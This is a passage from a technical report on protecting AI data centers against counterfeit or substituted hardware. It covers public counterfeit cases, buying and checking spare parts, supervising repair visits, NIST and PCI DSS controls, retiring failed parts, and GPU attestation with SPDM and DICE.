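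In 2007 his team found a suspicious transistor during an inspection of a military depot. It came from IT Enterprise, a company that was run from a house in California and had won $2.7 million in Pentagon contracts. The owner found parts online and had them sent straight to military depots. A separate inquiry found counterfeit chips in at least five of the company's shipments since 2004. The owner denied wrongdoing and blamed her suppliers. The Pentagon banned the company in January 2008, but that July the purchasing center was still trying to locate parts it had bought from the company. An operator whose records don't show which parts went into which machines could have the same trouble with a bad supplier's parts.

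Over ten years, others came to present a guess by one engineer, Ernst, as the view of experts in general. Toohey, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, told a Senate committee in *Counterfeit Semiconductors* (2011) that "some experts" had estimated 15%. His footnote leads back to the BusinessWeek article. The association's *Detecting and Removing Counterfeit Semiconductors in the U.S. Supply Chain* (2018) quotes him as saying just "experts" and gives no source for the estimate.

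Official inquiries have counted suspected counterfeits but have not established how common they are. Defense contractors reported about 1,800 suspected cases over two years, covering a million parts, to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2011), but the percentage can't be calculated without the total number of parts they bought. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in *Defense Supplier Base* (2010) that the extent of counterfeiting in the Pentagon's supply chain was unknown. GAO found that the Pentagon had no common definition of a counterfeit, and that few people reported cases to the government's shared database because they worried about the legal consequences. That database received 526 reports of suspected counterfeits in fiscal years 2011 to 2015, according to GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016).

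Even an accurate rate for the Pentagon in 2008 would be a poor guide to AI servers. Much of the military's spending on spare chips was for planes and ships that were 10 or 20 years old, and it bought some of those chips through small brokers. Operators of AI servers mostly need current parts, which they can get from the manufacturer.

### How far the public cases go

There are 14 cases, counting each of the six schemes against Cisco's replacement service separately and the three fake graphics cards of 2026 as one. Thirteen were about money and one was about spying. Some of the accused were never shown to be guilty in the accounts cited, and the IT Enterprise owner denied wrongdoing.

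| Case | Where the swap happened | How long it lasted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet embassy copier | Service visit | Most of the 1960s | Unclear; public in 1996 |
| Michaels | In stores | About three months | Banks' fraud reports |
| Barnes & Noble | Probably in stores | Unclear | Maintenance and inspection |
| Fake iPhones | Returns to Apple | 28 months | Unclear |
| Six schemes against Cisco | Returns and advance replacements | About a year or more | Cisco's investigators in Simon's case |
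| IT Enterprise | Military spares | At least three years | Depot inspection |
| Aksoy | Resale | At least seven years | Customs seizures |
| Used Seagate drives | Resale | Unclear | Buyers reading a second log |
| Fake graphics cards | Resale | Unclear | Repairers and a dealer |

The motive for a substitution doesn't reliably indicate what the part does. The thieves at Michaels and Barnes & Noble wanted money, but the equipment they used to get it secretly copied data, as the camera in the embassy did. These three cases are the closest to what an AI company would fear from a malicious part. In the other 11, the victim got something worn, relabeled, fake or stolen, or got nothing back.

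None of the 14 cases involves a malicious part entering an AI data center through a repair, and no such case has become widely known. The attack is feasible, since researchers have built malicious replacement parts in laboratories. The lack of a public case is reassuring only to the extent that the public would be likely to hear about one.

Ordinary fraud has a good chance of becoming public. Someone who sells thousands of bad parts has thousands of customers who might complain, and prosecutors announce convictions. If counterfeit GPU boards were common in AI data centers, some customer would probably have said so by now.

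A targeted attack could stay secret much more easily. For it to become public, the operator would have to notice something odd, trace it to one part and decide to tell people. The part may also have gone back to the vendor as failed before anyone suspects it. An operator that found out might stay quiet for fear of losing customers or being sued. Suppose, for illustration, that each such attack had a 10% chance of becoming public. After five attacks, the chance that none had become public would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. After 30 it would be about 4%. On that assumption, the lack of a public case is good evidence against dozens of attacks but very weak evidence against a few.

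The embassy's copier stayed out of the news for more than 30 years, and most of today's large AI clusters are only a few years old, so an operator can't use the public record to rule out an attack aimed at its own machines. It can still reasonably expect most of the bad parts it receives to come from people who want money.

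## Buying, checking and storing spares before they are needed

Most checks that could expose a substituted part take hours, and some depend on an answer from the manufacturer. There is no time for them while an engineer is waiting to repair a broken server, so an operator that wants to check replacement parts properly needs to have them before anything breaks.

### Where to get spares

New parts from the manufacturer or an authorized distributor have the shortest history, but they usually cost the most and can take months to arrive when demand is high. The order should specify that the part is new, because manufacturers often don't promise that replacements sent under a warranty or support contract will be new.

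Other server makers have terms similar to NVIDIA's, which allow refurbished parts in DGX repairs. Supermicro, which builds GPU servers, may supply a "functionally equivalent or refurbished Product or components" if it can't replace a failed product from stock within 30 days. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) runs an exchange service for customers who do their own repairs. According to the service's 2017 data sheet, the parts "may be new or equivalent to new in performance". This standard concerns how well a part works, so a board could meet it after years in someone else's data center.

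Exchange stock is still attractive because the support contract often covers the cost and delivery is fast. HPE, for example, tries to ship within one business day. But the operator has to ask for a refurbished board's history. A large customer may be able to negotiate for repair records, or for parts that contain a root of trust to always be new.

An operator can't tell a part's history from its outside. HPE publishes the checklist it follows when it remanufactures used products for resale. Staff scrap any memory module or disk without its maker's seal of authenticity, overwrite the drives, install the latest firmware and run the processor and memory for up to 24 hours. They remove the old labels, make new ones and pack the product in a new HPE box. The warranty period restarts when the product ships. The checklist also includes a serial number update, which could mean assigning a new number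 or copying the existing one into a new board.

All this is honest. According to *HPE Renew Program*, a leaflet from the distributor PivIT Global, HPE sells the refurbished products as its Renew range for at least 15% less than the new equivalents, and their product numbers end in R. But a clean label and an unopened box don't prove that a product is new, because it may have been carefully repacked.

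Independent maintenance companies are often cheaper. ICD's sales page, *Dell Third Party Maintenance*, advertises savings of 40% to 60% over Dell's own support and a catalog of more than 15,000 compatible parts. ICD says the parts come from "certified channels" but doesn't name the channels. PCSP, an independent reseller, is more open about its parts and promises "serviceably used" replacements. Dell can cancel the warranty on a machine that contains third-party products it did not provide, so independent maintenance mostly suits servers whose warranty has already run out.

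Brokers trade in surplus parts from many owners. They are sometimes the only source of a discontinued part and may have it in stock, but they may know nothing about it except who sold it to them. Their parts are cheaper but come with less warranty protection. The *General Warranty* from MiTAC, another server maker, excludes refurbished products and anything bought from a surplus or auction dealer, and Supermicro covers only the original purchaser. Some dealers do disclose a part's condition. DiscTech's *Dell SATA 600* lists used server drives with at least 95% of their design life left, and a drive that matches that description isn't a substituted part.

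Parts from the operator's own retired machines cost little, need no delivery and have the best-known history, if someone kept the records. The verifier may have had the part's key since the old machine was new. However, these parts are worn, and many fit only machines of the same generation. If the operator rented the old machine to outside customers, one of them may have changed the firmware, so the part needs the same firmware checks as a purchased one.

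The best sources of GPU boards, motherboards and other parts that run firmware are the manufacturer and the operator's own retired stock, followed by vendor exchange. A broker is a reasonable place to buy rails and heat sinks, but a GPU board from a broker would have to be very cheap to make up for the extra checks and the missing warranty.

An operator can also hide its identity from the seller. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalog of safeguards that US federal agencies work from, lists "blind or filtered buys" and purchases through intermediaries. A seller who doesn't know the customer can't tamper with a part specifically for that customer. But an intermediary is one more company that handles the part, and the manufacturer then has no record of selling it to the operator. A large operator can get some of the same benefit by having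 identical spares for all its sites delivered to one warehouse, so that suppliers don't know which data center will use them.

### Checks on arrival

Staff should first check the outside of the parcel. NIST lists inconsistent packaging, broken seals and incorrect labels as signs of tampering that staff may see before accepting a delivery. Anybody can buy a new seal, so seals work better if they are numbered and the sender tells the operator the numbers separately.

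Next, staff should check the serial number with the manufacturer, using contact details from the contract, not the box. They should ask whether the number exists, which model it belongs to, when and to whom the manufacturer sold the part, and whether the part has ever come back for repair. Supermicro can probably answer most of these questions, because it asks customers for the invoice number and serial number before it approves a return.

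Staff should compare a spare's firmware with a good copy from the manufacturer before overwriting it, because overwriting destroys any evidence of an attack. They should then overwrite it with the good copy even if the two match. But malicious firmware can return a clean copy when read, or falsely report a successful update. Reading the memory chip directly with separate equipment avoids this problem, but it takes longer and isn't possible on every part.

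A new drive's usage records should show almost nothing, though the people who sold used Seagate drives as new had reset the main one.

Finally, the part should run for a day or so in a machine that has no real data and no connection to the working network, while staff measure its speed and record any traffic it tries to send. This test could have exposed the reseller's servers in NIST's invented case before they went into service, but a hidden function that waits for a date or a command would still pass. Staff should also restore the test machine's own firmware between parts, because one bad part could otherwise infect every spare tested after it.

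| Check | Counterfeit part | Altered genuine part | Concealed history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging and seals | Careless fakes | If somebody opened the box on the way | Rarely, since refurbishers use new boxes |
| Serial number, confirmed with the maker | Usually, if the maker says who bought it | No | Often, if the maker shares repair records |
| Firmware, read and rewritten | Often | Altered firmware, but not added hardware | Sometimes, from old versions or settings |
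| Wear records on drives | Sometimes | No | Yes, unless somebody reset them |
| Test in an isolated machine | Dead or slow parts | Only if the hidden function runs during the test | Only if wear affects performance |

The biggest gap in checking spares is detecting a chip that somebody has added to a genuine board. NIST's suggestions include x-rays and side-channel analysis, which looks for unusual patterns in things like power use. Comparing a board's x-ray with that of a known good board could work, but few operators could do this for every spare. If one board in a batch of 200 has an extra chip, a random sample of ten has only a 5% chance of including it.

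### Registering spares before the repair

While a spare is in the test machine, staff can also record its cryptographic identity. They challenge it as the verifier would and note the public key that verifies its response. The entry should also include the serial number, firmware measurements, supplier and date. If the manufacturer has sent a list of keys separately, staff can check the recorded key against it.

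When a server needs a part, the work order specifies one spare from this register. After the repair, the verifier accepts only that spare's key, so any other board causes a mismatch.

The register also makes a mismatch much easier to interpret. Without it, a swapped board and an unrecorded repair both show an unknown key. With it, an unrecorded repair shows the key of a spare in stock, and staff only have to correct the paperwork. A board from outside shows a key that isn't in the register, which gives staff good reason to keep the machine out of service until they find an innocent explanation.

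The operator still has to trust the part at first contact, but registration lets that contact happen on a quieter day and with different people. It therefore protects the part's route from the test bench to the server. If somebody altered the board before it arrived and the arrival checks missed the change, the operator registers the altered board and later accepts it. Even after registration, if somebody adds a chip to the board in the storeroom, its key stays the same and still matches the register. Repeating the firmware measurements at installation catches only changes to firmware that the part measures.

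Many parts, such as fans and most power supplies, have no key to register. Staff can instead record the part's serial number, photograph it and put it in a bag with a numbered seal. Whoever takes the part out must then check the seal number to tell whether somebody has opened the bag.

The register becomes a target because anyone who can edit it can add the key of a board they brought with them. NIST asks organizations to prevent and monitor unauthorized changes to records of a part's history. Operators should log every change to the register and should not let the person who fits a part also create its entry.

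A replacement that a vendor delivers within four hours arrives too late for most of these checks to be done before the repair. One solution is to repair the server with a spare that the operator has already checked, then check the vendor's replacement and keep it as a spare. The operator should agree this with the vendor first, since NVIDIA, for example, tells DGX customers to use only the replacement it supplied.

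The extra stock is small for a large operator. If checks take three days per part, an operator that replaces 3,000 GPUs a year would have about 25 parts in testing at any time, and one that replaces 500 would have about four. An operator with a handful of servers may find even two idle GPU boards expensive, and could instead ask the vendor to send the replacement's key when it ships the part.

### Storage and random allocation

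Registered spares belong in a locked room with a log of who enters. Failed parts need a separate locked room, because a failed board and a good spare of the same model look alike.

Storerooms often issue the oldest part first so that nothing sits on the shelf for years, which makes the next board easy to predict. An attacker who alters that board and then causes a fault in a chosen server can be fairly sure the board will be installed there. If software picks at random from 20 identical boards after the fault occurs, the chance falls to 5%. Even if the altered board stays in stock and staff replace the other boards as they are used, the attacker needs to cause 14 faults in the same server for a better than even chance, and that many would attract attention.

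The software has to choose which spare board the technician takes. A technician who may take any board will probably take the nearest one, and an attacker can arrange which board is nearest.

Random allocation doesn't protect against an attacker who is willing to settle for any machine. It is also weak in a small pool, since with two boards on the shelf, the attacker has a 50% chance of reaching a chosen machine at the first attempt. Keeping a separate shelf of carefully inspected spares for the most sensitive servers has a similar weakness, because anyone who can get at that shelf knows where its boards are going. An operator that does this needs to guard the small pool more closely than the large one.

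Picking at random also leaves some boards on the shelf for a long time. With one repair a week from a pool of 20, a board has a 7% chance of still being there after a year. Supermicro's standard warranty on a motherboard bought on its own covers parts for one year and offers advance replacement for only 120 days. NVIDIA's support for a DGX spare bought early in the system's support period ends when that period does. Picking at random from only the ten oldest boards cuts the chance of a year's wait to about 1%, but raises the attacker's chance per fault from 5% to 10%. That seems a fair trade for most operators.

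### What NIST and IPC ask for

NIST's supply chain controls cover most of this in general terms. SR-9 requires a tamper protection program, and NIST names substitution as one of the threats. NIST considers it essential to combine strong identification with ways to resist or detect tampering, but lets the organization choose the methods.

NIST control SR-10 requires inspections for tampering. The organization decides which components to inspect, and whether to do so at random, at fixed intervals or when there is a reason, such as a change in the packaging or the seller. The control's discussion concerns parts that have left areas the organization controls, so SR-10 fits a board returned from the workshop better than one altered in the storeroom.

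SR-11 requires a policy for detecting counterfeits, keeping them out and reporting them. An optional enhancement, SR-11(3), adds regular scans for counterfeit components. NIST's only example is scanning a web application, which doesn't show how to scan a GPU board.

NIST's SR-11(2) requires organizations to "maintain configuration control" over parts awaiting service or repair and repaired parts awaiting return to service. This applies even to federal systems in the lowest of NIST's three risk categories, according to myctrl.tools' *SR-11(2) Configuration Control For Component Service And Repair*. FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services, extends the requirement to all components, according to myctrl.tools' *SR-11(2) Component Authenticity*. NIST normally discusses how to meet a requirement, but for this one it has written only "None".

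An operator could use the spares register to record one state for each part, such as failed, away for repair, in testing, in stock or issued. Nobody could move a part or change its firmware without making an entry. A board that comes back from repair would go through the arrival checks again, even if it is the same board the operator sent out.

NIST recommends avoiding custom configurations so that attackers can't easily single out the buyer's orders, but it also notes that customized parts make substitution easier to detect. An operator can get some of both benefits by buying standard parts and adding its own marks after they arrive.

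The electronics trade body IPC, now the Global Electronics Association, covers the manufacturing supply chain in its *Standard for the Management and Mitigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* (IPC-1792, 2022). Under the standard, each factory sends digital certificates with its products and keeps a list of the certificates for the parts inside them. If a factory discovers an attack, it warns its customers, who search their lists and pass the warning on until it reaches whoever has the finished product.

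Repairs make those lists wrong. The Global Electronics Association's *IPC-1792 Cybersecurity*, its guidance on rework, repair and replacement, gives the example of a maintenance company that replaces a hard drive whose factory later reports an attack. If the lists still show the old drive, the customer gets a warning about the whole machine and may shut it down unnecessarily. If the lists show only the new drive, the customer gets no warning and never learns that the machine once contained a suspect drive.

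The guidance describes the corrected lists as "somehow updated" but doesn't explain how. The Global Electronics Association wants manufacturers and maintenance companies, including independent ones, to keep the certificate records current after a product ships. It suggests linking the records to the customer's configuration database, but doesn't specify who should send an update, in what form, or how anyone would check it.

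An operator can avoid both errors in its own register by adding entries without deleting old ones. If it records when each part went into a machine and when it came out, it can respond to a warning about a drive factory by finding every machine that has or used to have those drives. An independent maintenance company may be able to name only the part in its warning, so the operator needs this record to find the machine.

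## Controlling the repair visit and the part that is removed

Even a checked and registered spare can be lost or swapped between the storeroom and the server, so the operator must be able to show afterwards where each board went. Each step of the visit guards against a particular failure, and skipping or bypassing a step should leave a mismatch in the records.

| Step, in order | Failure it prevents | Trace of a breach |
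|---|---|---|
| Confirm the fault with the operator's own tests | Replacing a healthy part because of a faked fault | An RMA with no test result, or a removed part that works |
| Match the visit to a ticket the operator opened | A visit or delivery nobody asked for | A door-log entry or parcel with no ticket |
| Confirm the engineer's identity with the vendor | A false technician | A visitor the vendor has never heard of |
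| Isolate the machine and remove its secrets | Theft of data or passwords | Logins or traffic from a machine that should be offline |
| Issue the spare named in the work order | A board the engineer brought along | A key the verifier doesn't expect |
| Have a second person watch | A swap or an added part while the server is open | Footage of one person working alone |
| Record serial numbers and photographs, before and after | A swap nobody can reconstruct later | Numbers or pictures that contradict the work order |
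| Control laptops, drives and diagnostic tools | Malware carried in, or data carried out | A log entry for an unapproved device, or changed firmware |
| Keep the machine out of service until acceptance | A substituted part doing real work | A job that started before the acceptance entry |

### Before anyone opens the server

Error reports from a broken server are weak evidence, because malicious software on it can fake them. Staff should restart the server from a known good copy of its operating system and see whether the fault comes back. Many GPU faults clear after a reset, so restarting also avoids some repair visits. The test won't expose an attacker who has damaged the part or altered its firmware, because the fault will come back and look like an ordinary failure.

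The operator should create its own ticket before there is a vendor case, and the visiting engineer should be able to quote the ticket number. Any extra work the engineer offers to do while the server is open, such as fitting a free upgrade, needs another ticket.

To confirm who the engineer is, staff should phone the vendor on a number from the contract, not one from the engineer's badge or a recent email. They should ask for the engineer's name, employer, ticket number and expected arrival time. If the engineer works for an agent, the vendor may not know the name, so the operator should ask for it when booking the visit. The call stops impostors but not a real engineer who has been bribed or recruited, and it would probably not have stopped the repairman who fitted the camera in the Soviet embassy's copier.

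Next, the operator moves all work off the machine and disconnects it at the network switch, since a setting on the machine itself is easier to undo. Staff remove or lock the drives and cancel the passwords and certificates that let the server log in to other systems. Some of these are easy to forget because they are stored in the management controller, a small computer on the server's board that lets staff control the machine remotely. Turning off the power clears the server's main memory and the GPUs' memory. Technicians can often change fans, power supplies and drives while a server is running. Having the operator's own staff do this work is simpler than isolating a running machine for a visitor.

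### While the server is open

The second person, who escorts the engineer, has to understand what the engineer is doing. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, wants an escort to have the authority to direct the engineer and to know the equipment well enough to follow the work. A security guard may have the authority but probably couldn't tell one GPU board from another. The escort also shouldn't work for the same contractor as the engineer.

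The escort should collect the spare, check its seal and scan the serial numbers, so that the engineer isn't the only source for the record. The old board should go straight into a bag with a numbered seal when it comes out, because otherwise two boards that look the same may end up side by side on a bench.

Photographs of both sides of the new board, and of the inside of the server before and after the repair, can reveal an extra cable or card, but not a chip under a heat sink or a change to firmware. They may be most useful months later, when a warning about a supplier arrives and somebody needs to know what a board looked like on the day of the repair.

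An engineer's laptop can alter a server's firmware without leaving any unfamiliar part behind. It is safest for the operator to lend the engineer a laptop with the vendor's diagnostic software already installed. If the vendor won't allow that, staff can scan the engineer's drives, let the laptop connect only to the isolated server, and measure the firmware again afterwards. Google removes or disables exposed ports on its machines and locks the remaining ones in firmware, so a visitor has fewer places to plug in a device.

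After the engineer leaves, the server should stay out of service until someone else decides it can return. The software that assigns jobs should enforce that decision, because a note on the door is easy to ignore when customers are waiting for the machine.

### The NIST maintenance controls

Four controls in NIST's catalog cover most of the repair visit and the handling of removed parts. One of them, MA-2, requires an organization to schedule, document and review repairs, to approve and monitor them wherever they take place, and to approve the removal of any component for repair elsewhere. After a repair, staff must check that any security controls it could have affected still work. Rerunning attestation would be one such check.

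NIST lets each organization decide what its maintenance records contain. It suggests including the date and time, the work done, the names of the workers and the escort, and the components removed or replaced, but it doesn't mention serial numbers or keys. An operator should add both to its own list, because a record that reads "replaced GPU board" might satisfy an auditor and still be useless for tracing the board.

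MA-3 covers tools that somebody brings in or downloads for a repair. The basic control requires the organization to approve and monitor them. Optional enhancements add inspecting the tools for unauthorized changes and checking drives for malicious code. Another enhancement covers equipment that may hold the organization's information, such as a diagnostic laptop that has copied a server's logs. Staff must keep this equipment on site unless they confirm that it holds none of the organization's information, wipe or destroy it, or get an explicit exemption.

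NIST's MA-4 control covers remote maintenance, such as when a vendor's support engineer logs in to look at a fault, sometimes days before anyone visits. It requires each session to be approved, strongly authenticated, recorded and closed when the work is done. An attacker who finds a session still open could use it to cause another fault.

Under MA-5, which covers maintenance personnel, the organization keeps a list of authorized workers or companies, checks the authorization of anyone who works unescorted, and has technically competent staff supervise everyone else. For engineers who come at short notice, NIST suggests temporary credentials that are valid once or for a very short time. Listing companies is much weaker than listing individual workers, because anyone the company sends is then authorized.

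MA-5 also lets an authorized technician work alone. That makes sense for protecting information the technician is already allowed to see, but the operator's own technician can swap a board as easily as a visitor can. On the most sensitive servers, a second person should be present whichever of them does the work.

FedRAMP's *Maintenance (MA)* reproduces the May 2026 edition of NIST's catalog, in which the wording of these four controls is unchanged. FedRAMP requires MA-2, MA-4 and MA-5 for cloud services in its classes B, C and D, but MA-3 only in C and D, so a class B service can meet the requirements without controlling engineers' tools. For engineers who lack the necessary clearance, a NIST enhancement calls for staff to escort them, and to wipe the server's memory and remove or disconnect its drives before the work starts, but FedRAMP requires only the escort in class C.

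### PCI DSS requirement 9.5

The payment card industry deals with substitution more directly. Requirement 9.5 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, applies to devices that read cards, such as the terminals thieves replaced at Michaels. It doesn't bind AI data centers, but they face much the same problem.

Merchants must keep an up-to-date list of each device's make, model, location and serial number. They must also inspect the devices' surfaces periodically for tampering or substitution, and since March 31, 2025 they have had to set the frequency of these inspections through a risk analysis. They must train staff to verify an outside technician's identity before allowing work on a device. The training must also cover how to ensure that nobody installs, replaces or returns a device without verification.

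The council's guidance suggests checking for a valid work order and phoning the maintenance company. It warns that criminals dress as repair staff, carry toolboxes and may know where the devices are. For inspections, it suggests comparing a device with photographs of one known to be secure, or marking the casing and its openings with an ultraviolet pen, since criminals often replace the casing to hide their tampering. An operator could mark its GPU boards the same way when it registers them.

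The guidance also describes criminals who mail a shop a "new" terminal with instructions for swapping it and return postage for the old one. If the shop complies, the criminals have their device inside the shop and a genuine one to study. Shops rarely get such parcels, so an alert employee might be suspicious. But an AI data center regularly receives replacement boards with return labels, so its staff would be able to recognize a false one only by the missing ticket.

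This wording comes from version 4.0.1, which became the only active version after December 31, 2024, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1*. The council was still issuing guidance for it in July 2026, including a document that Malone (2026) announced in *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*. The council also asked for comments on the standard that summer, so the wording may change.

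### A site with thousands of repairs a year

Escorting every repair visit takes only a few staff. If an operator replaces 3,000 GPUs a year and each visit takes two hours, escorts will spend 6,000 hours a year on these visits, or the working time of three or four people. Keeping the escorts attentive is harder, because somebody who watches four routine repairs a day will soon stop looking closely.

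Phoning to verify each engineer also works poorly at a large site, where the same few engineers may come every day. Staff who have phoned about the same person 200 times will stop phoning. It is better to verify each engineer thoroughly once, issue a badge, and have the vendor send a daily list of names and tickets through an agreed channel. The vendor must also report at once when an engineer leaves the job, or that person's badge will remain valid.

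The regular hand inspection that PCI DSS requires for terminals does not suit servers well. At 20 minutes each, opening 12,500 servers once would take more than 4,000 hours and probably cause some faults. Attestation can do some of this inspection remotely, for parts that support it. Staff can still reopen a random 5% of repaired servers. An engineer who regularly fits bad boards would then have a better than even chance of being caught by the fourteenth bad board, but one who does it once would have only a 5% chance of being caught.

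Matching events to tickets works better as a site grows, because software can do it. Google combines signals from its racks and machines, such as a rack door alarm and a signal that somebody has opened a server's case. Its systems can respond by stopping sensitive services, wiping exposed data, disconnecting the rack from the network and moving the work elsewhere.

A legitimate repair sets off the same two signals, so software like this has to check them against repair tickets. Each ticket should cover one machine for a few hours, because a ticket for a whole rack could hide an intruder's work on any machine in it. Ticket errors will cause some false alarms, but not necessarily more than staff can handle. With 25 repairs a day, if 1% of tickets name the wrong machine, staff would have about one false alarm to investigate every four days.

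A small site can rely on phone calls and a knowledgeable escort. A large site should automate its handling of tickets, serial numbers and return to service, and keep its escorts for the most important servers.

### Wiping and retiring the removed part

The removed board should stay in its sealed bag, in the room for failed parts, until the operator has accepted the replacement. If acceptance fails, investigators will want both boards. In the meantime, staff can also run the old board in the isolated test machine to see whether it was really faulty. NVIDIA allows ten days to return a DGX part, which is enough time for this but leaves little to spare.

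Drives need the most care. The July draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) distinguishes three methods. "Clear" defeats simple attempts to recover data, "purge" should defeat a well-equipped laboratory and may leave the drive usable, and "destroy" leaves the drive unusable. Overwriting a solid-state drive may miss data because the drive keeps spare cells that ordinary commands can't reach. If a drive has failed, overwriting may be impossible, and destruction may be the only option.

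Encryption makes this easier, because erasing the key on a drive that has always encrypted its contents makes the data unreadable in a fraction of a second. The draft warns against relying on this if somebody stored sensitive data before turning encryption on, or if a copy of the key survives in a backup. The operator also has to trust that the drive erases the key. The final version, which NIST published in September 2025, gives fuller guidance on erasing keys but leaves the details of most other methods to outside standards. Google (2016) described tracking every hard drive from its first use until staff had verified its erasure or destroyed it, and a drive awaiting return to a vendor needs the same kind of record.

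Once the power is off, a GPU board holds much less data than a drive, mostly firmware and perhaps logs. A motherboard is more sensitive because its management controller may store passwords and network settings, and the board usually carries a TPM (Trusted Platform Module), a security chip that holds keys and records what firmware the machine started.

The operator also has to retire the part's identity in the verifier, preferably as soon as the board leaves the server. The operator should mark the entry as removed, with the date and ticket number, rather than delete it, and the verifier should refuse that key anywhere in the fleet. If the entry were deleted and the board came back, a verifier that relies on trust on first use would treat it as a new board, and a verifier that accepts any device from the manufacturer would accept it too.

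A retired board may come back for innocent reasons. If an operator draws 10% of the boards in a vendor's shared pool, it will get back about one in ten of its own repaired boards the next time the vendor issues them. The verifier will recognize such a board unless the workshop replaced the chip that holds the key. Staff should then put the board through the arrival checks and register it again, keeping the old entry. NIST's IA-4 control also calls for waiting a set period before giving one device's old identifier to another. Reusing a retired board's name for its replacement makes both boards' histories harder to read.

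The operator can prepare some chips for a new owner. Clearing a TPM removes the keys its owner created but leaves the endorsement key, which identifies that particular TPM, so the operator can still recognize it later. Some newer root-of-trust chips store an owner's public key and run only firmware the owner has approved. The operator should release its ownership of such a chip before returning it, or the next owner may not be able to use the board. The next owner should check that this was done, because otherwise anyone who still holds the old owner's private key might be able to approve firmware for the chip. A dead board can't carry out these commands, so the operator can only retire the board's identity in its own systems and decide whether to destroy it.

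### Returning the part or destroying it

An operator that wants to keep failed parts under a retention service has to arrange the service before anything breaks. HPE (2016) described a service for parts other than drives that let the customer keep memory, processors, system boards, controllers and network cards. GPUs were not on the list. The customer had to tell the support agent before the replacement that they were keeping the part, copy out its label for HPE, and then destroy it or take it out of use permanently.

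HPE's retention service covers only parts that have failed, so an operator that keeps a healthy board after a wrong diagnosis may have to pay for it. It also excludes parts that have reached their usage limit. In HPE's parts service for companies that build its hardware into their own products, retention must cover every eligible part in a covered system, so a customer cannot buy it for only one sensitive drive.

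Whether to destroy a part depends on its price and on what someone could learn from it. Suppose that keeping a failed GPU board instead of returning it costs $30,000, keeping a failed drive costs $500, and a leak would cost the operator $100 million. Destroying the GPU board is worthwhile only if returning it carries more than about a 1 in 3,300 chance of such a leak. For the drive, the threshold is 1 in 200,000. Destroying every failed GPU board would cost $90 million a year if the operator replaced 3,000 of them annually.

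On these numbers, an operator should destroy failed drives that it can't reliably wipe, and return most GPU boards. It can return a motherboard if staff have cleared the TPM and management controller. If the board is too damaged to clear, destroying it is probably worth the price when the server handled valuable models or customers' data. The operator can be less strict if the secrets on a part have expired or staff canceled them before the visit, because nobody can use them after that.

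A returned board could also be altered and end up in somebody else's server. Destroying the board prevents this, but mostly protects other customers, because the operator's own replacements still come from the same pool.

Destruction needs a witness as well, because boards and chips meant for scrap have resale value. NIST's draft advises against shredding or pulverizing for anything but the least sensitive data, because storage is now so dense that these methods may not work. It lists melting and burning among the alternatives. The Australian Signals Directorate requires the removal of labels that could connect equipment with its owner or earlier use. The operator should also destroy those labels and give the vendor the serial numbers of the destroyed parts. Otherwise, somebody could put a genuine label on a counterfeit board or use the serial number to claim a free replacement.

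## What each kind of replacement part can prove when first switched on

When the engineer leaves, the server is out of service with a new part installed, and the operator has records of where the part came from and who fitted it. The part may also provide evidence, depending mostly on its type. A modern data center GPU can sign a detailed statement about its firmware, but a memory module can't sign anything.

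### An SPDM exchange with a new GPU

SPDM sets out the messages that one component uses to check another. In HPE's servers, the management controller sends the requests. With an NVIDIA GPU, software on the server can send them through the GPU's driver. A user on NVIDIA's developer forum lists the steps in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

The verifier needs the GPU's certificates, and there are usually several. The maker's root key signs a certificate for another key, which signs the next certificate, and so on down to the individual GPU's. This way, the maker avoids signing every device's certificate with its most valuable key. The verifier already has the maker's root certificate, so it can check each signature in the chain. It should also check that the maker hasn't revoked any of the certificates.

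The verifier then sends its random number, and the GPU signs that number together with the GPU's firmware measurements. The verifier checks the signature against the public key in the GPU's own certificate, the last in the chain.

In HPE's servers the random number is 32 bytes long, which makes a repeat practically impossible, but the person or program requesting the measurements may leave it out. An operator should always supply its own number, because otherwise it has to trust the management controller to ensure the reply is new.

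The verifier then compares the measurements with values the maker has published. NVIDIA keeps signed lists of these values in an online service, according to its *Architecture Overview*. A wiki page of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) shows some of the entries, which cover GPU drivers and the firmware on GPU boards, network cards and switches. Each entry is for one version, so a match shows that the GPU runs a version NVIDIA published. That version could be an old one with a known flaw, so the operator also needs a list of the versions it still accepts.

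An operator can make the comparison itself or send the GPU's reply to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed result containing many separate findings. Those listed in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* include whether a certificate has been revoked and whether the service could read the published values for the board's firmware. Separate findings are useful after a repair because a mismatch in the driver, which is software on the server, probably means the server needs an update, while a mismatch in the board's own firmware is a reason to look at the new board.

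No supplier checks the whole machine. Intel describes an arrangement in which its service checks the protected software environment on the processor and NVIDIA's checks the GPU. The operator has to combine the results, and neither service covers the power supply or the cables.

### How DICE makes a key depend on the firmware

If firmware takes its own measurements, someone who altered it could make it return the original version's fingerprint during the exchange. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) addresses this by making the device's keys depend on the firmware it starts. DICE was developed by the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that also writes the TPM standard.

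The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Certificate Profiles* (2026), a draft that the group published for comment in July, summarizes the method. It starts from the device's own secret, S. When the power comes on, fixed hardware computes the fingerprint h(F₁) of the first piece of firmware and combines it with the secret:

C₁ = f(S, h(F₁))

The hardware gives C₁ to that firmware but keeps S to itself. The firmware then does the same for the next piece:

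C₂ = f(C₁, h(F₂))

This continues until all the firmware has started. Each piece can generate a key pair from the value it received. The function f is one-way, so nobody can calculate S from C₁.

If somebody alters F₁, its fingerprint changes, so C₁ changes too, and the device generates a key that doesn't match the maker's certificate. The altered firmware can't generate the old key because it never receives S.

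If someone has altered only F₂, the first key is still correct. The unaltered F₁ uses that key to sign a certificate for the next key, and the certificate includes the fingerprint of the altered F₂. The verifier then sees a valid signature on a fingerprint that isn't in the maker's list. NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor, works roughly like this. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, one of the card's certificates contains a fingerprint of the hardware configuration and the first changeable code, and the next contains a fingerprint of the firmware that runs afterwards.

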